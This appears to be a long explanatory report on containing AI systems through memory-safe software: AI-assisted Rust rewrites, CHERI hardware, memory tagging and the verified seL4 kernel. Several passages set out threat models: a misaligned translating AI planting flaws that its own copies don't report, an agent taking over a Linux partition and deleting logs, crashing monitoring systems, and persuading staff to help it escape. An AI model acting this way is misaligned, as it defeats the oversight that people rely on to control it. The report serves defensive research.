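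Until recently, rewriting was too slow and expensive for most projects, and AI translation was poor. In *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025), the best model solved 15% of the tasks in a benchmark of 100 C projects, or 37% when it could repair its mistakes.

By May 2026 a model could translate a large program into a memory-safe language. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 do much of the translation into Rust, which took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one copy of the model translated each file and at least two others, told to assume the code was wrong, looked for mistakes. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the Rust version has also been tested in everyday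 use. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change.

Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that translating Bun from Zig to Rust would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Gergely adds that such a project needs an extremely thorough set of tests and an engineer who knows the code well. Bun's tests make a million separate checks, and they worked on both versions because they were written in TypeScript. Many old C libraries have no comparable tests.

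A program written in Rust can still have many places where memory errors are possible. Sumner chose an almost line-by-line translation of Bun and planned to reduce the unsafe code later. Vanek, in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, cites a count of 13,000 unsafe blocks when the new version replaced the old one. The copies of the model that reviewed the code caught an error that the compiler had accepted, which would have made the program use freed memory and then free it again. Bun also still relies on large C and C++ libraries.

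Google's security team used AI to help rewrite a smaller project, the image library giflib, in Rust. *Scaling Memory Safety*, from Google, presents the rewrite as a way to deal with memory errors in the outside C and C++ code that Google's products depend on. The team used differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on large numbers of generated inputs and looks for differences in their behavior. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version ran as fast as the original but that the AI's translation still needed human oversight.

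The US defence research agency DARPA wants to automate the whole process. Its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) combines AI with conventional code analysis. In the approach Larson describes, a conventional translator first produces a crude Rust version, and developers test later rewrites against it. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's work on testing at scale whether the C and Rust versions behave the same. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a project that aims to prove mathematically that they do.

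A separate proposal, the Great Refactor, would convert 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030. daily.dev puts its budget at $100 million, or a dollar a line. At Bun's rate, the AI would cost about $31 million. The rest might not pay for enough human review of the translated code. IFP, a think tank that supports the idea, says the time needed for that review is now the main bottleneck.

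Rewriting can also introduce new flaws. In April 2026 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, disclosed 44 vulnerabilities (CVEs) in a Rust rewrite of coreutils, the basic Linux commands for copying, moving and deleting files. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* reports that none was a memory error. The largest group was race conditions, in which an attacker swaps a file after the program checks it but before the program uses it. Others came from small differences in behaviour between the new and old commands. The worst gave an attacker full control of the machine. Ubuntu kept the C versions of the copy, move and delete commands in its next release because of the race conditions.

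The C originals have had at least nine memory errors since 2021, so the rewrite did remove the type of flaw it was meant to. But the old commands also contained decades of fixes for other problems, and the rewrite's developers had to rediscover some of them. An automatic translation that follows the original closely should lose fewer of those fixes, but it will also copy the original's logic errors. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI translation on 2,653 C programs and found that some types of vulnerability carried over into the Rust.

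A misaligned AI translating code into a memory-safe language could plant a flaw in the software meant to contain it. Copies of the same model might not report the flaw, and differential fuzzing would probably miss one that only a very rare input triggers. A proof that the old and new programs behave identically would rule out any added behaviour that the proof covers. Without such a proof, developers should have people or an unrelated model review AI-written code for a sandbox.

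Some C code may not need rewriting. Fil-C, a new compiler for C and C++, adds a garbage collector and tracks which memory each pointer may access. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) explains that a program compiled this way stops when it tries to read outside a buffer or use freed memory. Some of Fil-C's supporters argue that this makes it safer than Rust, whose unsafe blocks can bypass the checks. However, Fil-C checks programs as they run, so it can't reject a faulty program in advance as Rust's compiler does. Garbage collection is also poorly suited to most kernels.

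## What capability hardware and memory tagging block

Capability hardware could stop about half of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ systems code from letting an attacker take over a system, and most programs would need only recompiling and small changes to benefit. But at the end of 2026, few products with it are on sale, and those are small chips for embedded devices. Memory tagging, which gives weaker protection, already ships in phones and laptops, but experts working with an AI bypassed Apple's version in about a week.

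### How CHERI checks a pointer

The leading design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010. On an ordinary processor a pointer is only a number, and any code in a program can make one up. CHERI replaces the number with a capability. On a 64-bit machine, a capability has 64 bits for the address and another 64 for the bounds and permissions in compressed form (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, *CHERI*, 2024). One further bit, the validity tag, shows that the capability is genuine. Programs can't write to the tag directly.

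Suppose a program asks for a 16-byte buffer and receives boxes 1600 to 1615.

1. The allocator, which hands out memory, already holds a capability for a much larger region. It makes a copy that covers only boxes 1600 to 1615 and allows reading and writing but not running code, and gives this copy to the program.
2. The program writes to box 1615. The processor checks that the tag is set, that the capability permits writing and that the address is within bounds. The write passes all three checks and goes ahead.
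3. The program writes to box 1616, one byte past the end. The bounds check fails, and the processor raises a trap (a forced interruption) before anything in memory changes.

An attacker might try to alter the capability instead. The processor has instructions that shrink a capability's bounds or remove its permissions, but none that do the reverse. If the program gives another piece of code a read-only capability for the first eight bytes, that code can't turn it back into one for all sixteen. If an attacker overwrites any part of a stored capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working.

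None of this relies on a secret. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) argues that defences based on secrets have not lasted, because attackers find ways to leak them. Watson and colleagues report that researchers have proved mathematically that the instruction set of Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, enforces key rules such as the correct comparison of bounds. The proof covers the design, so it would not reveal a mistake in a manufactured chip.

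### Freed memory

Bounds don't help when a program keeps a pointer to memory that it has freed and reused. The hardware doesn't solve this alone, but its tags let software find every pointer in memory without mistaking an ordinary number for one. When a program frees a buffer, the allocator quarantines the memory and reuses it only after a sweep has found and revoked every capability that points into it. In the restaurant program, the old pointer might still reach Alexandria's cancelled booking until the sweep, but it could never reach the next guest's details.

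A simple sweep would freeze a large program for several seconds at a time. Microsoft describes ways to shorten the pause. The sweep can skip text, images and other data without pointers, which typically fill about 80% of the memory that programs reserve while running. Newer versions do most of the sweeping while the program runs.

Two gaps remain. The sweep doesn't cover the stack, the memory that each function uses until it finishes, because programs reuse it too often. The second gap matters more for confining an AI, because it is in the kernel. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, cancels old pointers in ordinary programs but not in its kernel (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*). Kernels reserve and free memory very often, sometimes for every network packet, and Li and colleagues say it is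 not yet clear that a practical way to cancel old pointers there exists. Use of freed memory was one of the main methods in the attacks on kernels and browsers that Google counted in 2025.

### Compartments

Capabilities can also divide a program into compartments that are protected from each other. Code in a compartment starts with very few capabilities, and it can reach only the memory those capabilities cover, plus whatever it can reach through other capabilities stored there. An image decoder, for example, might hold one capability for the compressed picture and another for the output, so an attacker who took over the decoder would gain access to little else.

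Browsers already separate risky code by running it in several processes, but processes use a lot of computing resources, and even well-divided programs have only a handful. Microsoft says that creating a CHERI compartment can take as little work as reserving a piece of memory.

It is hard to know what a compartment can reach. Suppose the restaurant program passes a booking to a compartment that prints receipts, and the booking contains a pointer to the full guest list. The compartment can now read the whole list, although no memory error has occurred. C and C++ don't help programmers spot this.

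Watson and colleagues list compartments as future work and say that using them changes the assumed adversary from an "imperfect programmer" to a "malicious programmer". An AI agent that runs its own code on the machine may be a malicious programmer in this sense, and the evidence that CHERI works against such an adversary is weaker. In versions of Linux and BSD adapted for CHERI, simple bugs can still let malicious code escape its compartment.

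### What share of vulnerabilities CHERI blocks

Microsoft has published two sets of figures on CHERI that look inconsistent. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed all the memory errors reported to the company in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. In its 2022 post, Microsoft cited its earlier analysis but said that CHERI's bounds checks and existing mitigations would have prevented about 43% of the "vulnerabilities" submitted in 2019, and that protecting freed memory would raise this to almost 70%.

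Both posts probably count only memory errors, and the two thirds from 2020 probably already includes protection of freed memory, as Watson and colleagues also describe it. Memory errors were only about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed, so if the 2022 figures covered vulnerabilities of every kind, CHERI would have to stop nearly all memory errors, and Joly and colleagues found that it doesn't. On the likely reading, CHERI would have stopped about 30% of all Microsoft's vulnerabilities with bounds checks (43% of 70%) and about 47% with protection of freed memory as well (67% of 70%).

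*Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes*, a 2025 document from the British government's research funder, UKRI, gives a higher range. It says CHERI would have stopped 70% to 100% of past memory errors, depending on the software package, but its headline claim uses only the 100%. UKRI ran the programme that helped to pay for Morello, and the document was written to promote adoption, so the lower end deserves more weight. Microsoft isn't neutral either, since it took part in Morello and designed its own CHERI processor, but it was at least testing the idea against its own backlog of bugs.

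Li and colleagues at the University of Utah, who work outside the CHERI project, examined 439 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels. At least two people judged each one. The team also compared CHERI with Rust on 234 Linux vulnerabilities from an earlier study of device drivers. Rust would have stopped 84% of those.

| Source | What it counted | Bounds checks, no protection of freed memory | With protection of freed memory |
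|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Joly and colleagues | Memory errors reported to Microsoft in 2019 | about 43% | 67% to 70% |
| UKRI | Past memory errors, by software package | not given separately | 70% to 100% |
| Li and colleagues | All kinds of kernel vulnerability | 35% | 61% |
| Li and colleagues | Linux driver vulnerabilities | 38% | 70% |

The Utah figures come from reading about the flaws, not from attacking a CHERI machine. They also count null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to anything. CHERI traps these errors, but an ordinary kernel usually crashes on them too, so CHERI adds little protection there. But Li and colleagues find that CHERI blocks the most severe flaws, which let an attacker read or write the kernel's memory at will.

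CHERI with protection of freed memory would probably stop **45% to 65%** of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ systems code from giving an attacker control. The lower end is close to Microsoft's result as a share of all vulnerabilities, and the upper end is a little above the Utah result for kernels. Without protection of freed memory, as in the current CheriBSD kernel, the estimate is **30% to 40%**.

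Rust removes more bugs than CHERI blocks, but CHERI protects code that nobody has rewritten in Rust. It can also add protection to Rust code. Li and colleagues point out that a mistake in an unsafe block can expose a program's entire memory, but that CHERI would still confine each pointer to its bounds. CHERI would probably have trapped the error that Mythos Preview found in a memory-safe hypervisor.

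### What CHERI misses

Even the restaurant's overlong name can get past CHERI. If the programmer stores the name and the table number as two fields of one booking record, CHERI's usual setting puts a single set of bounds around the record. The two extra letters stay inside those bounds and change the table number. A compiler can set bounds around each field, but Watson and colleagues warn that this causes problems for the common C technique of using a pointer to one field to reach the whole record.

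CHERI also permits some confusion between types. It stops a program from treating ordinary data as a pointer, but the program can still use a pointer to one kind of record as if it pointed to another. CHERI doesn't clear old data from memory that a program reads before filling it, or stop a program from freeing the same memory twice. Other tools can deal with both problems, and Microsoft assumes in its estimates that some of these tools are in use. Joly and colleagues built working exploits on a simulated CHERI system, so the remaining memory errors are not all harmless.

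CHERI does not prevent most logic errors. In 2026 the team behind CHERIoT, a CHERI design that Microsoft began for small embedded devices, checked it against the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness, which the American non-profit MITRE lists each year. Recompiling a program for CHERIoT would deal with six types. Dealing with five more depends on programmers following CHERIoT's recommended patterns, such as demanding a capability before opening a network connection. Another six would remain, most of them failures of access control.

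The team set aside the other eight of the 25 flaw types as rare on embedded devices. These eight, which include database injection, command injection and several website flaws, are common on a company's servers. CHERI's bounds checks would not stop them, so 14 types would remain on those servers.

### A flaw found by AI, tried on CHERI

One of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview exploited has since become a test of CHERI. FreeBSD (2026) issued an advisory in March 2026 on the vulnerability, CVE-2026-4747, which affected every supported version of the operating system. The advisory credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". A routine that checks signatures on network packets copied part of each packet into a stack buffer without checking that it would fit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the flaw was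 17 years old and that the model found and exploited it with no human help after the first prompt. According to Carlini and colleagues, the exploit gave an attacker without an account full control of a file server.

CheriBSD contains the same faulty code as FreeBSD. A Cambridge researcher studied the public exploits and reproduced the first step of the attack, the overflow, on CheriBSD. The processor trapped before the overflow could corrupt memory. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, says this turns a takeover into a crash and lowers the severity from critical to high. Davis helps to develop CHERI, and a plain stack overflow is the kind of flaw that CHERI handles best, so this case is little evidence of how it handles harder ones. But unlike a patch, the protection worked without anyone knowing about the flaw in advance, which matters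 more as AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

A crash can still do harm. In CheriBSD, the whole kernel stops and the server restarts, and the attacker can then send the same packet again. Carlini and colleagues say that repeated remote crashes from a different flaw, in OpenBSD, could bring down corporate networks or core internet services. Causing crashes would do little for an AI that wanted to steal data, but it might be enough for one that wanted to disrupt a hospital or disable a monitoring system.

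Software could in principle recover from the trap instead of stopping. Microsoft is wary of this because recovery code has often contained vulnerabilities. It suggests that shutting down the affected component is probably the only safe response. How much of the system shuts down therefore depends on how finely engineers have divided it. On CHERIoT, a fault can end one compartment's work and return control to the code that called it.

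### Memory tagging

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019 as a way to find bugs. MTE divides memory into 16-byte chunks and gives each chunk a four-bit tag, which is a number from 0 to 15, whereas CHERI's validity tag is only on or off. Every pointer also carries a tag, and the processor blocks an access if the pointer's tag differs from the chunk's. Suppose the buffer at bytes 1600 to 1615 has tag 5. The allocator gives the next chunk a different tag, say 9, so a write to byte 1616 through the buffer's pointer always fails.

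Whether tagging catches other errors depends more on chance. If a pointer jumps far past its buffer, or a program uses it after the memory has been reallocated, its tag may happen to match the tag on that memory. With random tags, this happens one time in sixteen (6.25%). If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one match in *n* attempts is 1 − (15/16)^n, which passes 50% at 11 attempts and 95% at 47.

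An exploit that has to guess three tags correctly in a row would succeed only once in 4,096 attempts. Each wrong guess normally crashes the program, which warns the defenders and may end the attack. A service that restarts automatically gives an AI another try, so operators who rely on tagging should limit restarts. However, an attacker who can read the tags doesn't have to guess, and Apple cites research showing that a side channel reveals them on Google's Pixel phones.

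Tagging is also coarser than CHERI. An eight-byte buffer fills only half a chunk, so if the restaurant program reserved eight bytes for a name, the last two letters of "Alexandria" would land in the same chunk and pass the check.

Tagging's great advantage is that it works with most existing software. Google offers it to Android users who join a programme for people at high risk, and Apple turned on a stronger form by default in 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air use it to protect the kernel and more than 70 other processes. The system checks tags at the moment of access, keeps them from leaking through known side channels and often reseeds its random number generator. It also keeps different types of data apart in memory, so an error is less likely to reach anything useful to an attacker.

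Apple's own attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones in the previous three years, but could not get any of them to work. Apple acknowledges that some errors survive, including overruns within a single allocation, but calls them extremely rare.

Apple says the protection also covers Macs with M5 processors. The security company Calif found two vulnerabilities in macOS on 25 April 2026 and had a working exploit on these Macs by 1 May. The exploit started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of the machine while the protection was on. Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout, but Calif says that getting past the new defence required human expertise. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) note in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that Apple had fixed the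 flaws by late July.

This was one exploit against a laptop, built by specialists who already had an account on it. It doesn't show that an AI could do the same alone, or that a remote attack would work on an iPhone. But the work took six days, and labs have released stronger models since. Apple said it aimed to make spyware much more expensive to develop, so tagging is better treated as making attacks harder than as making them impossible.

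No comparable public attack has defeated CHERI's bounds checks on a product, but this is weak evidence for CHERI because almost no products have used it.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Adapting software is no longer the main obstacle to using CHERI. Watson and colleagues report that adapting about 6 million lines of desktop software took three staff-months and changed 0.026% of the lines. The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines. Some large programs, including Chromium and Firefox, had not been adapted by 2024, although they could run on CHERI machines without its protections.

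It is less clear whether the slowdown is small enough for wide adoption. Microsoft says security features rarely spread if they slow a system by more than 5%, and almost never if they slow it by more than 10%. The lowest slowdown measured on Morello's design was 5.7%, on standard test programs with bounds checks but no protection of freed memory. Watson and colleagues estimate that the slowdown would be 1.8% to 3% on a more mature processor.

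The harder problem is that chip makers don't want to sell these processors until there is software for them, and software makers don't want to adapt their programs until the processors are on sale. The British programme paid for Morello partly to break this deadlock. Arm built Morello by modifying a processor design that cloud companies use, but made only a limited number of demonstration boards for research.

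Commercial capability hardware has started with small chips. In 2024 Watson and colleagues expected SCI Semiconductor, a British company, to ship its first CHERIoT devices from late that year, but the date slipped. In November 2025, CHERIoT (2025) said that the first chips, called ICENI, were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would follow in 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded SCI, reports that they had arrived by March. ICENI runs at up to 250 MHz, a small fraction of a server processor's speed.

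In September SCI raised £5 million to increase production. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026) reports the company's own figures of more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the ICENI range. These reports suggest that the chips are in early sales rather than widely available.

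An AI developer could soon use such a chip for a narrow job, such as guarding encryption keys or controlling a power switch that the AI must not reach. Running the AI's sandbox on CHERI would require a CHERI server processor, and there is no sign that anyone sells one. CHERI therefore does not yet block any of the 45% to 65% that it could block in data centres.

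## What a verified kernel guarantees

A verified kernel can guarantee that one program never writes to another's memory without permission, however clever the attacker, provided that the hardware works and the operator has set the permissions correctly. Unlike CHERI, it needs no new kind of processor. The leading example, seL4, already runs in cars and defence systems, but its isolation proofs cover only a few kinds of processor, and only one core of each. In 2026 AI made proofs much easier to write, so stating the right property to prove is now the harder task.

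### Why the kernel has to be small

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves out everything an ordinary program could do instead. The Linux kernel contains file systems, network software and device drivers, and a flaw in any of them can give an attacker the whole machine. seL4 moves all of these outside the kernel and keeps only a few basic jobs, such as dividing up memory, sharing out processor time and passing messages between programs.

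Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Linux has about 40 million. Heiser, whose university developed seL4, also cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which implies that Linux has 40,000 to 120,000 bugs. Many of those would be useless to an attacker, but OpenAI's single run confirmed 948 that an attacker could use.

The first proof that seL4's code is correct took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. According to Heiser, the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's size. If Linux's specification were 4,000 times as large as seL4's, a proof would take 16 million times the effort, or 176 million person-years. Splitting Linux into 4,000 independent parts would cut this to 44,000 person-years, but its parts depend on each other. Researchers have therefore proved a small kernel correct,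 and they run Linux on top of it.

### From specification to machine code

seL4's proofs connect four descriptions of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* sets them out, here from the most abstract to the most concrete:

1. The security properties are general rules, such as "a program cannot change memory that it has no permission to write".
2. The specification describes exactly what the kernel should do in response to every request. Researchers proved that a kernel that follows it also obeys the security properties.
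3. The C code is what the programmers wrote. The proof of functional correctness shows that this code does what the specification describes and nothing else.
4. The machine code is what the processor runs. On some processors, automatic tools prove that the compiler translated the C correctly, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Because each proof starts where the last one ends, the security rules hold for the code that runs. An overlong message cannot overrun a buffer in the kernel, because the specification does not allow it. The proofs also rule out logic errors that a rewrite in Rust would leave. For example, a kernel that mistakenly gave one program a page of another's memory might commit no memory error, but it would break the specification.

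seL4 records each permission in what its developers call a capability. The word means something different here from what it means in CHERI: the kernel keeps these records in its own memory, and they work on an ordinary processor. A program can use a piece of memory, or send a message to another program, only if it holds a capability for it.

The integrity property limits what a program can change. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) states that a program cannot write to memory for which it holds no write capability, and that the kernel will not write there on the program's behalf. The guarantee about the kernel matters because attackers often trick more privileged software into doing what they cannot do themselves.

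Confidentiality limits what a program can learn. It is harder to prove because information can travel indirectly. If two programs shared a pool of kernel memory, one could tell from a refused request that the other had been using it. seL4 has no such pool, so a program that asks the kernel for something that takes up memory has to supply that memory from its own share. This also supports a third property, availability, because one program can't use up the memory that another needs.

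### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about where the guarantee stops. The assumptions that matter most for confining an AI are these:

- The hardware does what its formal model predicts. If someone tampers with the processor, or a program triggers a physical fault in the memory chips, the guarantee no longer holds.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware, including the caches.
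- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a correct starting state.
- No device misuses direct memory access, which lets network cards, disks and graphics chips read and write memory without going through the processor.
- The developers identified every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory behaves normally. The proof checks the conditions they chose, but it can't show that the list is complete.
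- Timing doesn't count. The confidentiality proof covers information that the kernel stores, but not what a program could infer from how long things take.

The operator also has to set up the system correctly, because a kernel that enforces permissions perfectly will enforce bad ones too. seL4 has a tool that sets permissions from a written description, with a proof that the result matches the description, but only on some processors.

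Direct memory access is especially relevant to AI because the graphics chips that run most models use it. Processors often include a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory a device can reach. seL4 can use one, but no verified version of the kernel accounts for it. An operator could avoid this problem by running the model on one machine and giving it a sandbox on another without graphics chips.

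The record so far suggests that the proofs work. The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since researchers completed that proof in 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover. Independent researchers also used six years of processor time trying to make CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, produce wrong code. They found none of the middle-stage bugs that they found in every other compiler they tested.

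The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes three flaws outside the kernel's proofs. The first let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm chips. The second could let one virtual machine's kernel overwrite a single processor register belonging to another virtual machine. Both affected verified versions, because the proofs assume that cache management and register switching are correct. The third and worst let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified version for Intel and AMD processors.

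A later release followed an audit that concentrated on the unproved code. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. Given the audit's focus, it's no surprise that the problems were in unproved code, and the audit provides little new evidence about the proved code.

seL4's unproved assembly and boot code is about 1,540 lines long, so by Heiser's rule of thumb it should contain two to five bugs. If a sandbox built on Linux exposes only 1% of the Linux kernel, or 400,000 lines, the same rule gives 400 to 1,200 bugs in the exposed code. As a rough estimate, a version of seL4 that the proofs cover would therefore remove **at least 99%** of the kernel flaws that might let a program out of its partition. This estimate leaves out hardware faults and misbehaving devices, and the bugs in the unproved code may be more dangerous than average because that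 code runs with full control of the machine.

### Which processors the proofs cover

The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later news from Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the proof work. "No" under integrity or confidentiality means nobody has completed the proof for that version.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Supports virtual machines |
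|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, virtual machine version | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | No | No | No |

Most servers use Intel or AMD processors, where the proofs show that the kernel's C code is correct but not that it keeps programs apart. Only the 64-bit Arm version combines both isolation proofs with support for virtual machines, which an operator needs to run Linux. The Foundation doesn't list a machine-code proof for that version, so its users still have to trust the compiler. Compilers can introduce errors, and release 16.0.0 included a fix for one that GCC introduced on RISC-V.

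A bigger obstacle is that every proof assumes a single processor core, while a server processor has dozens. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on methods for proving concurrent code correct at this scale. Neutrality is building a cloud platform, Atoll, on seL4 and aims to prove that customers' workloads stay isolated from each other. As of late 2026, though, an AI company could not get a fully verified sandbox on an ordinary server.

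Proof coverage is growing. Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026. In June 2026 it also finished the RISC-V correctness proof for a version of the kernel that strictly limits each program's processor time. Such limits would help stop an AI from taking the processor time that its monitoring software needs.

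### Running Linux in a partition

seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, so few people could use it by itself. Users therefore usually run ordinary Linux in a virtual machine on top of it. This Linux has the same flaws as any other, and an attacker can take it over in the same ways.

Suppose an operator runs an AI agent inside such a Linux and, in a separate partition, a program that records the agent's actions. The agent exploits a flaw in Linux and gains full control of it. The agent can now read every file in its virtual machine, change any program there and delete the local logs. Then it tries to alter the recording program's memory. Linux decides which addresses its own programs use, but the processor translates each of those addresses a second time, using a table that only seL4 can change. That table has no entry for the recording program's memory, so the attempt fails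 even though the agent controls Linux.

Each virtual machine also has a helper program that imitates the devices Linux expects to find. Heiser explains that this helper runs outside the kernel and serves only one virtual machine, so an attacker who takes it over is still confined to the same partition. The July flaw on Intel and AMD processors broke this confinement by letting a malicious helper and a malicious virtual machine together take over the kernel. The confinement is part of the design on all processors, but it has been proved only on some.

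The agent can use anything the operator puts in its virtual machine, including passwords and open network connections, without having to attack seL4. An operator should therefore keep passwords, logs and network filters in other partitions. Engineers used the same kind of separation to protect the flight controls of a military helicopter that a red team attacked.

The partitions still have to exchange messages, and any message could carry an attack. seL4 will deliver a malicious message to the recorder if the agent has permission to send one, and if the recorder handles it badly, the agent may take over the recorder. So the programs that receive messages need as much care as the kernel. Most of these programs are under 500 lines in LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's university built on seL4. Its driver for one network chip has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. The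 university expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

### Whether a proof can hold an AI

seL4 is a good test of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no intelligence, however great, can do what is provably impossible. Two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, reply that a proof concerns a mathematical model and a written specification, not the world itself, and that the physical world has no adequate versions of either. Nobody could prove that an AI will never help to cause a pandemic, for example, without an exact mathematical account of biology and of how people behave.

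The claim that one program cannot write to another's memory is much narrower, and it is easy to specify in a way that captures what people want. It also rests on a good model of the processor, because engineers write a processor's rules first and then build the chip to follow them, whereas biologists have to work out a cell's rules from the outside. For this claim, Tegmark and Omohundro are right about the software. The proved code contains no flaw that breaks the rule, so even an AI that is a thousand times better at finding flaws will not find one there.

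Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about the chip. If a program uses some memory chips intensively enough, it can change neighbouring cells that it has no permission to write. The theorem is still true, but the machine no longer behaves like the model. The register flaw of July 2026 was a similar failure in software. The proof assumed that the kernel switched registers correctly, but on some chips it didn't.

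The seL4 Foundation accepts that every proof rests on assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check in other ways. A more intelligent attacker can't weaken the proof, but it will be better at finding where the assumptions fail. Defenders are still much better off, because they have to examine the hardware, the permissions and about 1,540 lines of code instead of 40 million lines, any of which might be flawed.

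The critics' objection is stronger against broader claims. For example, the claim that an AI cannot persuade an employee to help it has no formal specification, because nobody has a mathematical model of persuasion. Proof is a strong safeguard against an AI breaking out through the kernel, but it offers no protection against the AI persuading someone to help it escape.

### Proving the software through which an agent acts

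Even if a kernel isolates an AI's partition perfectly, the AI needs some channel out of it to do useful work. *Containment Verification* covers the software that provides this channel by turning a model's output into actions such as reading a file. Its proof applies to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents, and holds regardless of the model's goals or capabilities.

The proof establishes that the agent can read files only inside a chosen folder, can call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

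The paper assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world and that the three rules are the ones the operator really wants. It also assumes that the checking software, its compiler, and the short piece of unproved code that passes the model's requests to the proved part all work. The proof's value depends heavily on which tools are on the approved list. If the list includes a general command line, the agent can do whatever the command line allows, and the proof adds almost nothing.

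### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Until 2026, proofs like seL4's were too expensive for nearly all software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. The people who verified seL4 produced about 18,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate the work would have taken about 10,000 person-years. This comparison may overstate the labor saved, because the AI may write longer proofs than a person would, but even 1,000 person-years would have been infeasible for a project of this kind.

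The project chose a property that is easy to specify. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The researchers converted existing tests, so they didn't have to write a new specification for each library. The proof effort also turned up hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed, including a buffer overrun in libexpat, which reads XML files.

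This is a third way to deal with old C code, besides rewriting it in Rust or running it on CHERI. A library with such a proof keeps its original code and has no memory errors within the proof's limits. But it may still contain logic errors, such as the restaurant program's failure to check who is cancelling a booking.

Proving that a program does the right thing takes more human work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents proved properties of the machine code itself, for example that earlier messages stay secret if an attacker later steals a key. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program checks automatically. The proof also depends on about 26,000 lines, more than twice the length of seL4, that no program can check in this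 way because they define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves.

Neither project verified a complete kernel, and kernels are harder to verify. Heiser points out that the parts of a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another, so they are hard to verify one at a time. If AI can overcome this, it could close the gaps in seL4's proofs for Intel and AMD processors and for multiple cores much sooner than people could alone.

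### Why a cheap proof still needs the right specification

As proofs become easier to produce, people may trust the word "verified" more than they should. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the main difficulty is now writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but independent results support their argument.

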